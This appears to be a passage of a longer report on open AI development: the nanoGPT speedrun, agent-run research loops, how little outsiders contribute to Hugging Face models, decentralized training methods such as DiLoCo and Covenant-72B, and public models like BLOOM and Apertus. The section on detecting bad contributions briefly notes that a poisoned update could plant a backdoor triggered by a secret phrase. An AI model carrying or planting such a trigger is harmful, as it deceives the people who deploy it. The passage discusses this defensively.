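A community must be able to tell real improvements from lucky results. If about 98 of every 100 attempts to improve a model fail, a test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of failures would let through about five false successes alongside the two real ones. A test that wrongly passes only 1 per cent would let through about one false success.

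### The nanoGPT speedrun

Participants in one public contest have timed each step of this kind of search since 2024. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), anyone can compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million weights and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and 3.28 means that it gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the data. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that their average meets the target, with less than a 1 per cent chance that luck explains it.

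Everyone starts from the current record's published code. The table lists selected records, all from Jordan's list except the last, which is from djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

| Date | Old and new record | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | 45 → 31.4 min | Better learning rate, and a published method of encoding word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 min | Muon, a new way of calculating changes to the weights |
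| 14 October 2024 | 22.3 → 15.2 min | Several changes to the network's design, mostly from published research |
| 18 October 2024 | 13.1 → 12.0 min | Upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library |
| 19 November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for handling long texts efficiently |
| 4 January 2025 | 3.57 → 3.4 min | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 |
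| 16 January 2025 | 3.14 → 2.99 min | Five changes by six people |
| May 2026 | 81.8 → 81.2 sec | 36 new adjustable numbers in the attention layers |

Jordan contributed to records 2 to 10 but to none of the next eleven, so the contest soon stopped depending on its founder's ideas. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within about three months.

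By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques that contestants had substantially adapted added a further factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest added a further factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole gain. A METR researcher made these judgements with an AI model's help, and others might classify some records differently. Still, most of the gain clearly came from finding and combining existing ideas. Invention became more common later, once contestants had used up the published techniques. Only one of the first 20 records rested on a new idea, compared with a third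 of those after January 2025.

That early invention was Muon. When a network trains, a few directions usually dominate the proposed change to each table of weights. Muon rescales the change so that all directions count about equally. Jordan had developed parts of it in an earlier speed contest for image recognition, and tried the central step after another researcher, Jeremy Bernstein, sent him a draft paper. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2. Volunteers have no good way to return changed weights to the company that made a model, but the company can adopt their training method from a few lines of code.

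The list of records contains only successes, but djdumpling, who set the May 2026 record with two classmates in a course at Yale, also published the failures. The three tried a couple of dozen ideas, and one worked. They dropped about a third after a single run with plainly worse results, and ran most of the others eight times to separate small gains from noise. Several ideas made each training step faster, but the software took longer to prepare, which cancelled the gain.

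The idea that worked removes information that an attention layer, which combines information from different words, would otherwise pass on twice. The students' first version applied the correction at full strength and just missed the target. They then made the strength a learned value for each part of the layer, which improved the model enough to save 30 of 1,440 training steps. djdumpling thinks additions like this have an advantage over replacements, because a replacement must outperform a component that others have tuned for months.

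Some of the contest's gains carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 using the older method. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code the contest grew from, could beat GPT-2 for about $73 with his own project, nanochat. OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000. In a post reproduced in Willison (2026), Karpathy credits many of nanochat's latest improvements to the speedrun, though faster chips account for part of the drop in cost since 2019. All these models are tiny by current standards, and METR warns that tricks that help at this size may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger.

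### Volunteers' AI agents

In 2026 people began handing the search for improvements to AI agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it and decides what to try next. In March Karpathy released autoresearch, 630 lines of Python that let an agent edit a small model's training code, run it for five minutes, check the score and try again. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports 700 experiments in two days. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes a two-day run of 276 experiments, of which 29 found an improvement. Together, the 29 improvements made training about 11 per cent more efficient.

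Karpathy then called for agents to work together like the volunteers' idle computers that SETI@home used to look for signals from space. Others were already trying this. VentureBeat reported that on the night of 8 March, 35 agents on a network run by the company Hyperspace carried out 333 experiments without supervision.

The autoresearch@home project worked more like the speedrun. Its founders explain on HN Showcase that each volunteer's agent reads the current best result, tries a change on the volunteer's own GPU and publishes the outcome, including failures. Any improvement becomes the new starting point for everyone. BestHub reports that more than 80 agents ran over 2,300 experiments in four days. Volunteers needed a GPU to take part, but Austin Baggio, one of the organisers, wrote on Hacker News that he had rented one for a day for the price of lunch.

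Baggio also argued that anyone could check a result by running the published code for five minutes, but a reader in the same discussion reported that the links to the code led to missing pages. Reproducing a score would also not show that the improvement holds elsewhere. adlrocha's *Auto-research* notes that some of Karpathy's own gains did not hold up in a later session. It adds that hundreds of experiments scored on the same text may find changes that work only on that text, which is the earlier problem of false successes with a much higher rate of attempts.

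Hugging Face (2026) ran a challenge from 15 July to 2 August in which volunteers used their agents to try to reproduce individual claims in papers from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Participants published logbooks of what the agents did, including simplifications and failures, and an automated judge checked the logbooks. Hugging Face offered 750 grants of GPU time, which ran out within two days of the start.

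Companies can run the same kind of search with more computers. The best autoresearch@home model scored 0.9372 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that the company Recursive reached 0.9109 with its own automated system and cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

The company Prime Intellect tested how much such systems depend on volunteers' published work. It used a newer track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change little besides the optimiser (the method for updating the weights) and try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. They did so largely by combining and tuning methods that volunteers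 had published, some during those same two weeks. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* and made 153 runs with 18 models from several developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 without seeing anyone else's solution, while the latest claim by human contestants stood at 2,600. The stronger models did better mainly because they ran more careful experiments and went back to ideas they had rejected. Almost every model found the same winning ideas and none found a fundamentally new method, so a thousand volunteers whose agents all run on the same few models are making far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

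## How much open AI developers work together

People clearly build on each other's work in the nanoGPT speedrun and on r/LocalLLaMA, with its cycle of complaint and correction, but both communities are unusually active. Several groups of researchers have counted activity across whole platforms to find out what is typical, and they found little direct cooperation on the models themselves.

### Software projects and models compared

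*From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared 1,428,792 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, with 1,440,527 models on Hugging Face. Both sites keep each project in a repository, a folder with a history of every saved change. Each saved change is called a commit. People can report a fault or ask a question in a public thread, called an issue on GitHub and a discussion on Hugging Face. They can also mark a project as a favourite with a star on GitHub or a like on Hugging Face.

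| Per repository | GitHub average | Hugging Face average | GitHub median | Hugging Face median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,464 | 10.65 | 24 | 2 |
| Issues or discussions | 35.9 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stars or likes | 143 | 0.93 | 16 | 0 |

On average, software projects had more than 100 times as much of each kind of activity as models. The median software project had 24 commits, only 12 times the median model's two. A few enormous projects pull the GitHub averages up. One repository has almost 72 million commits, which can hardly be the work of people, and it alone adds about 50 to the average of 1,464. Ye and Zhou removed accounts whose names matched a list of known bots, but some automated activity evidently remained.

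The GitHub sample may also favour popular projects. Ye and Zhou drew it from about 438 million repositories, in groups sorted by number of stars. Half of the projects in the final sample had at least 16 stars, while most projects on GitHub probably have none. On Hugging Face, by contrast, they collected almost every model they could reach.

A bigger problem is that people use repositories differently on GitHub and Hugging Face. Programmers usually save their improvements to a program in the same repository for years, while someone who improves a model usually publishes the result as a new one. If 100 people each fine-tune Qwen and upload the result in two commits, Hugging Face gains 100 repositories with two commits each. If 100 programmers each make two changes to the same program, GitHub has one repository with 200 commits. Some of the gap therefore comes from where people put their work.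 But this also affects users, because everyone who installs the program gets all 200 changes, while someone who wants a better Qwen has to pick one of the 100 versions.

Ye and Zhou also studied collaboration on the 10,000 most popular projects on each site. They linked any two people who had made commits to the same project. The average developer had 422 links on GitHub and seven on Hugging Face. When they instead linked projects that shared a developer within a year, the pattern reversed. The average model had links to 68 others, and the average software project to only one or two. Popular programs mostly have their own teams, while the same small groups produce many of the popular models.

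### Who changes a model and who talks about it

Ye and Zhou found that 79.55 per cent of the people who made commits to models published by organisations belonged to the publishing organisation, and another 19.36 per cent worked for Hugging Face. The remaining 1.09 per cent were outsiders. These figures exclude models published by individuals, and therefore most of the derivatives that outsiders publish under their own names.

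GitHub does not show enough about who belongs to which organisation to allow the same check. Ye and Zhou instead cite a 2018 study by Dias and colleagues, in which outsiders made 56.7 per cent of the commits to software projects owned by companies. Since outsiders usually contribute less often than employees, counting people instead of commits would probably make the contrast even greater.

Discussions are far more open. Only 9.01 per cent of participants belonged to the publisher. Ye and Zhou used an AI model to sort the threads by subject and checked 100 of its labels by hand. On GitHub, 42.7 per cent of threads reported bugs and 28.2 per cent suggested improvements. On Hugging Face, the largest groups were problems using the model (40.0 per cent) and reports of how well it performed (22.3 per cent). One user, for example, reported that a Llama model gave better answers to plain text than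 to text in the usual chat format, a tip that helps other users but doesn't change the model.

Most models attract no discussion. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected 1,122,334 models from Hugging Face, covering May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent had received a comment or a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept or refuse. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments fell steeply in the first 50 days. Interest tended to decline more sharply for models that had attracted more people, whereas popularity generally helps a software project to last.

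Many of these people move on to the next model. Choksi and colleagues followed discussion of models tagged MLX, after Apple's software for running AI on its own computers. Discussion picked up with each new release, then died down until the next. They saw similar patterns among people interested in art, finance and role-playing. Across the whole site, there were 769 per cent more comments in the last three months of the study than in the first three. Choksi and colleagues call these communities nomadic, and compare the pattern to a software project that suffers a hostile fork every 50 days.

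The constant movement between models makes the right to fork less useful, because a dissatisfied group that copies a model and organises around the copy may find that everyone else has already left for a newer one. But a model's short life does not always mean failure. People abandon old models mostly because better ones have come out, and they can take what they learned with them.

### Why outsiders contribute so little to the original

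Ye and Zhou interviewed ten people who had worked on both open-source software and open models. Some of the obstacles to collaboration they described come from the nature of weights, which nobody can review line by line or divide among independent teams. Training is also hard to repeat exactly. The same training on a slightly different system may produce a different result, so it is difficult to check a claimed improvement or build on it in small steps.

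The interviewees also cited money and data as obstacles. One said their company had invested over $500 million in the previous year and spent 70 per cent of it on computing, which no individual contributor could match. Companies keep their best training data to themselves, and this obstacle is growing. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with publicly available training data accounted for 79 per cent of downloads up to 2022 but about 39 per cent in 2025.

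The available tools don't help much either. Git, the system that both sites use to track changes, can show which lines of a program somebody changed, but it treats a file of weights as one unreadable block. One interviewee's team was testing software that divides the file into pieces and stores only those that have changed. That would save space and make versions easier to trace, but a reviewer still couldn't see what a change does.

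Finally, the companies are rivals and have little wish to help each other. Even willing partners would struggle to agree on who deserves credit when one supplies data, another computers and a third the ideas. Better tools and published training recipes could remove some technical obstacles, but not the cost or the rivalry. Six of the ten interviewees worked for technology companies and only two for independent communities, so volunteers might emphasize different obstacles.

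### Family trees

People who cannot change an original model can still build on each other's versions of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* provides the best evidence of how often they do. It counted 191,072 links on Hugging Face between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and 40,922 chains of three generations, in which someone fine-tuned a model that was itself fine-tuned from another.

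Each model in these trees has only one parent, so every chain of three corresponds to one model with a grandparent. Dividing the two numbers shows that about 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models were based on another fine-tuned model, while the rest came directly from the model at the top of their tree. Only 10,965, or about 6 per cent, had a great-grandparent.

Even 21 per cent may overstate how much volunteers build on each other. If a company lists its chat model as a fine-tuned version of its own base model, a hobbyist's version of the chat model counts as the third generation, although only one hobbyist was involved. A few lines of descent, however, run to nearly 40 generations.

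Reuse also depends heavily on a few versions in the middle of a model's family tree. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, 18 of them direct. The other 128 all descended from two of those 18.

Someone who wants to build on a fine-tuned model needs to know how its maker trained it, but this information tends to get lost. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives carry a notice that software generated the description. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also compared the labels that developers attach to their models, such as task, licence and language. Two derivatives of the same model tended to have labels more like each other's than like the original's. Developers who may never have been in contact often make the same kind of change. For example, many started from a multilingual model and listed only English for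 theirs.

The trees show only the parents that developers declare. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also left merged models, LoRA adapters and quantised copies out of its count of generations. Merges were rare, and the other two seldom have descendants, so including them would probably not make the proportions look more collaborative. Undeclared parents are a more serious gap. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method for inferring missing parents, but the method assumes that the collection contains every intermediate model, which is doubtful for a public site because people delete models or never publish them.

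Volunteers do at least test many of their versions on the same benchmarks. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) selected 1,981 models of American or Chinese origin from a Hugging Face leaderboard, of which 1,792 were community derivatives and the rest were official releases. Shared scores help people find the better versions, even if the makers never talk to each other.

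### Who makes the models that others build on

Probably only a few per cent of Hugging Face users have published a model. The 1.12 million models that Choksi and colleagues collected came from 247,838 accounts, and Hugging Face counted 13 million users a year later. Downloads are even more concentrated, with 1 per cent of models accounting for 99 per cent of them in one earlier analysis cited in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*.

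*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the 100 most popular developers for over 90 per cent. Then Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that volunteers adapted to different artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 per cent to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to increase again, as DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of recent downloads.

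Three accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22 per cent of recent downloads, and they mainly convert and compress other people's models. Their choices therefore affect which models most people can easily run.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) shows more clearly where base models come from, though it covers only about 1,500 prominent language models. Between November 2023 and March 2026, people downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. Most of the Chinese downloads, 942 million, were of Alibaba's Qwen models.

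Developers' choice of base model changed even faster. Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent. Thousands of people who choose their own projects now rely on the same supplier, which matters for any claim that open AI spreads power.

The people who collected these figures have their own interests. Lambert and Brand campaign for more American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps their case. Four of the nine people behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* work at Hugging Face, which benefits from looking like the centre of a thriving community. But both groups find that China is ahead of the United States. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, it leads by 17.1 to 15.8 per cent among models released in the most recent year.

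That lead is much narrower than the one Lambert and Brand found because the two studies count downloads differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes image, speech and classification models and counts at most one download per user per day. It also credits a repackaged copy of Qwen to the account that repackaged it. Lambert and Brand largely exclude repackagers and count every request for a file.

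Neither method counts users. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test may download the same small model every time it runs. One of vLLM's tests, for instance, kept downloading an obsolete model called OPT-125M. Small models also get more downloads because more people can run them. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

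Lambert and Brand therefore also used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models on many hosts and records how much text each model processes. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most-used open models by August 2025, although it was still second in total downloads in March 2026. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 handled 27 per cent of the text processed by the listed models a month later, although few people had downloaded it. OpenRouter has its own customers and prices, so it is no more representative than Hugging Face, but its data also show that use has shifted towards Chinese models.

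### Customers of finished products, or a different kind of collaboration

Sceptics can argue from this that companies are only distributing finished products through what they call a community. In this view, the company decides what to build, builds it in private and releases it when it likes. Outsiders provide free publicity, testing and technical support but have no say in the next version. Choksi and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that open models have communities of users rather than developers.

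Their case studies give it some support, because the activity they describe looks a lot like customer service. On the page of Whisper-large-v2, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, a single Hugging Face employee wrote 29 per cent of the comments, mostly to answer technical questions. Some of the busiest threads about Llama 3 came from people whom Meta had refused access. Pull requests on most models correct the documentation.

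However, ordinary customers can't modify a product and give the new version to everyone else. Defenders of open development can also reply that researchers who look for collaboration on a model's page miss what happens elsewhere. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 language-model projects and identifies six areas of collaboration: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community activities. In most projects, a small, selected group develops the model, and a much wider group joins in after its release. Exceptions include BLOOM, which had over 1,000 contributors before its release.

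In the interviews, reuse counts as an indirect form of collaboration, in line with the definition of distributed collaborative autonomy given earlier. The interviews show where people cooperate but not how often, because the researchers deliberately chose projects that involved collaboration. Ye and Zhou's interviewees mention similar work, including shared collections of prompts, new tests and organised searches for questions that a model gets wrong. In some partnerships, a large company supplies computers and its partners contribute specialist knowledge and data.

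Counts of activity on Hugging Face leave out nearly all of this collaboration. Someone who fixes a bug in llama.cpp makes a commit on GitHub, so Ye and Zhou's comparison would count it as ordinary software development, if their sample included the project at all. EleutherAI's volunteers mostly talk on the chat service Discord and use Hugging Face to store weights. People may discuss a model at length on Reddit even if its Hugging Face page has no comments.

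A model's page can also host real development. Geneformer, a model that analyses the activity of genes, has an open licence and a maintainer who represents a group of researchers. The maintainer replied when users asked for missing code or raw data, and outsiders made substantial technical contributions, presumably to the code around the model and not its weights. This is only one case, but it suggests that some companies get little outside help because they don't do much to invite it.

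The sceptics are largely right about base models. Companies produce nearly all the popular ones, outsiders hardly ever contribute to the official versions, and most fine-tuned models are made directly from a base model rather than from another fine-tuned model. The sceptics' argument is much weaker for tools such as llama.cpp and vLLM, which are open-source software in the ordinary sense. Data sets and tests fall in between, because many people can add to them, but companies seldom release the data that matter most.

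None of these studies followed the same people from one site to another, so it is still unclear how much of the total effort goes into each kind of work. Choksi and colleagues propose following the nomadic groups this way, which could show how many of the people who leave a model's page after 50 days still work together elsewhere.

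## Training a model without a central laboratory

A community that depends on companies for its base models is only partly autonomous, since the companies can stop releasing them. To end that dependence, many computer owners can pool their machines over the internet to train one model, or a public or charitable body can pay for an ordinary training run and publish everything about it.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

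In ordinary pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the weights, processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model. The groups average their gradients, apply the same change and begin the next step. No group can continue until this exchange is complete, and the exchange happens several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

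A gradient has one number for every weight, so at 2 bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 10 billion weights is 20 GB. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94 per cent of the time. Data centres avoid this with links that carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second. Home connections are slower than the one in this example. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, at which training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years.

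### DiLoCo

The computers don't have to agree after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, described a method that several pooled runs have since adapted. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant, or worker, starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each worker trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text. Worker i ends up with the weights θᵢ.
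3. Each worker sends only the difference between its old and new weights, θ − θᵢ.
4. The network averages the differences: Δ = (1/k) × the sum of (θ − θᵢ) over all k workers.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. The workers copy the result and start again.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and two workers move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The average increase is 0.04, so plain averaging gives 0.54, halfway between the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been rising steadily goes a little higher. This worked better than plain averaging in the tests. With plain averaging and a single exchange at the end, the method would amount to merging, which hobbyists already do with fine-tuned models.

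If the workers in the earlier example exchange their changes every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 160 seconds, so they spend 97 per cent of the time computing. Receiving the others' changes takes longer in practice, but the less frequent exchanges make a slow link usable.

The workers' copies of the model may diverge, making their average worse than a model trained in the ordinary way. In Douillard and colleagues' main test, eight workers reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the error by only 2.9 per cent. But the largest model they tested had 400 million weights. According to Epoch AI, later work found that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing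 power. If that trend continued to 10,000 workers, they would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

### Smaller messages and divided models

Workers can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained a model with 72 billion weights using a compressed version of DiLoCo. For each block of 4,096 weights, a worker sends only the 64 largest changes. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send it in full at 32 bits per weight. This cuts the data for the whole model by a factor of 146, from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The worker keeps the changes it did not send, shrinks them by 5 per cent and adds them to the next round's, so a small change that always goes in the same direction is eventually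 sent.

With this method, an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run organised by Prime Intellect, needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model one-seventh the size.

DiLoCo still requires every worker to hold the entire model. For Covenant-72B, each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. The company Pluralis divides the model instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which each computer holds one of seven consecutive stages of the model and text passes through one computer at each stage. One graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough to take part.

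This creates a different communication problem, because the computers must pass on the results of each stage. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the results passed between two stages total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a link of 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that these results always follow a restricted pattern. A computer can therefore send a hundredth as many numbers, and the next computer can reconstruct the full results exactly. Several computers hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average a random 5 per cent of their weights while training continues.

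### Detecting bad contributions

The owner of a data centre can trust its own chips, but a participant in an open network may send a useless or copied update to collect a reward, or try to sabotage the model. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, ran the project on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that rewards people for contributing computing power, so participants could have earned money by cheating.

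Its defence was a program called a validator. The validator takes a sample of participants, applies each one's update to the model, and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small batch of text. It then compares the improvement on text the network had assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the participant did the work, the update should improve predictions more on the assigned text. An update copied from another participant probably won't, and gets a negative score. Because one small test is noisy, the validator also keeps a ranking over many rounds. The system rescales unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted 17.

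These checks catch laziness and crude sabotage. They are weaker against a careful attacker, because an update could both improve predictions on ordinary text and teach the model to misbehave when a secret phrase appears in its input.

Pluralis relies more on controlling who can join. A company server checks that each new computer is running unmodified software, assigns it a stage, and issues it a signed credential that soon expires. The other computers won't communicate with any computer that lacks one. Only Pluralis' own computers average the weights.

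### The largest pooled runs

The table combines figures from Lidin and colleagues, Avraham and colleagues, and Epoch AI. The amount of computing was measured for Pluralis-8B and estimated for the others using a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Open to anyone | Operations | MMLU |
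|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 machines at once | No | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | No | 29 × 10²² | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | Yes, with eight B200s | 48 × 10²² | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, about 60 at once | Yes, with a suitable GPU | 3 × 10²² | Not reported |

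Consilience, from the company Nous Research, did no better than guessing, although Lidin and colleagues tested a version from an unfinished project. Covenant-72B was the first of these models to score well. It slightly beat the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, which scored 65.6 after training on almost twice as much text, but Covenant-72B did worse on several tests of common sense.

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, however, and models are much better now. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports scores of 83.4 for Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open-weight model from a small American start-up, and 89.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gap comes from later training, because Trinity reasons at length before it answers and Covenant-72B does not. Arcee trained Trinity's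 base model in 33 days on 2,048 GPUs, and the project cost about $20 million. A community that could raise that much money would currently do better to rent a cluster than to pool its members' machines.

Another company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes Covenant's claim to the record. It says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. In its press release, the company promises to publish the weights of a retrained version, but those would not allow anyone to test the original.

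### How open the open runs were

Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular idea of volunteers training a model at home. The run lasted 40 days, from May to June 2026, and computers joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. The system processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre would have. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 separate internet addresses that asked to join. Only 208 got in, because the system admitted only about 60 contributors at a time.

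However, the typical contributor was probably not using a home computer. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has, which suggests that many were rented servers. The company also supplied every computer in the first and last stages and four in each stage in between. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, and describe a network without a central operator as a goal. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run that replaced some of the central coordination, but that run was a systems test on only 62.4 billion tokens.

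Pluralis' long-term plan conflicts with open development in another way. Pluralis wants to train models whose complete weights no participant can ever obtain, so that contributors can charge for use of the models and share the income. That could give people a reason to contribute on a large scale. But outsiders could not copy or modify such a model without permission, so the project would lack one of the three conditions of distributed collaborative autonomy. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights under a permissive licence.

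Covenant later left Bittensor, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralisation theatre". Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off Covenant's rewards and removing its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. A project that leaves, as Covenant did, can keep its model but loses the network that supplied its computers.

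Two of the pioneers, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have used their networks mainly to improve other companies' models. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* describes a reinforcement learning run that started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and used hardware that anyone could contribute. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. This suits slow connections because participants spend most of their time generating attempts and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, in a central cluster, and announced in June 2026 that it had joined Nvidia's coalition for developing Nemotron models. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that Nous post-trained entirely over its Psyche network, starting from another company's base model, Seed-OSS-36B.

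### How far pooled computing could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest company models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, finished soon afterwards, leaves that gap about as large. The computing used in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

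Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up with the frontier. It thinks the problem of slow connections can be solved and that the hard part is getting enough computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. In 100 days at its peak rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, around 40 times as many as were used to train Covenant-72B and enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which was enough for a frontier model in 2025. So volunteers alone would remain well behind, and matching the frontier would take a financial incentive on the scale of Bitcoin's.

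The twentyfold growth looks harder to sustain given the 2026 runs. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and the Pluralis runs were much smaller.

Companies can also use these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from a large company's training across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible run of the second kind, spread over a dozen sites with a combined power supply of 10 gigawatts. Better methods for training across distant computers therefore won't necessarily narrow the gap between communities and companies.

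### Public and nonprofit models

The first large attempt at the second route was BLOOM, in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated volunteers and academics, who split into working groups on areas such as data and model design. They trained a model with 176 billion weights on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. By the rule of thumb used above, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations, a scale similar to that of the largest pooled run four years later. BLOOM is long obsolete, and its contributors never trained a successor of that size together.

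A permanent institution can keep releasing new models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has released several generations of its OLMo models. Its employees make the decisions, and it publishes the data, code and copies of the model from different stages of training. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, released in November 2025, also lets people trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. This work costs far more than a single grant could cover. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models.

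Ai2's newest base models are meant for research, not for competing with Kimi. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, small enough for researchers with modest equipment to study how a model learns.

Switzerland's Apertus is a public project in the stricter sense. Two state universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They used a publicly owned supercomputer to train the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, over ten times as many as Covenant-72B. The developers left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, and published the means to reconstruct the data. Apertus was still clearly weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models of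 its time, so computing power explains only part of the gap.

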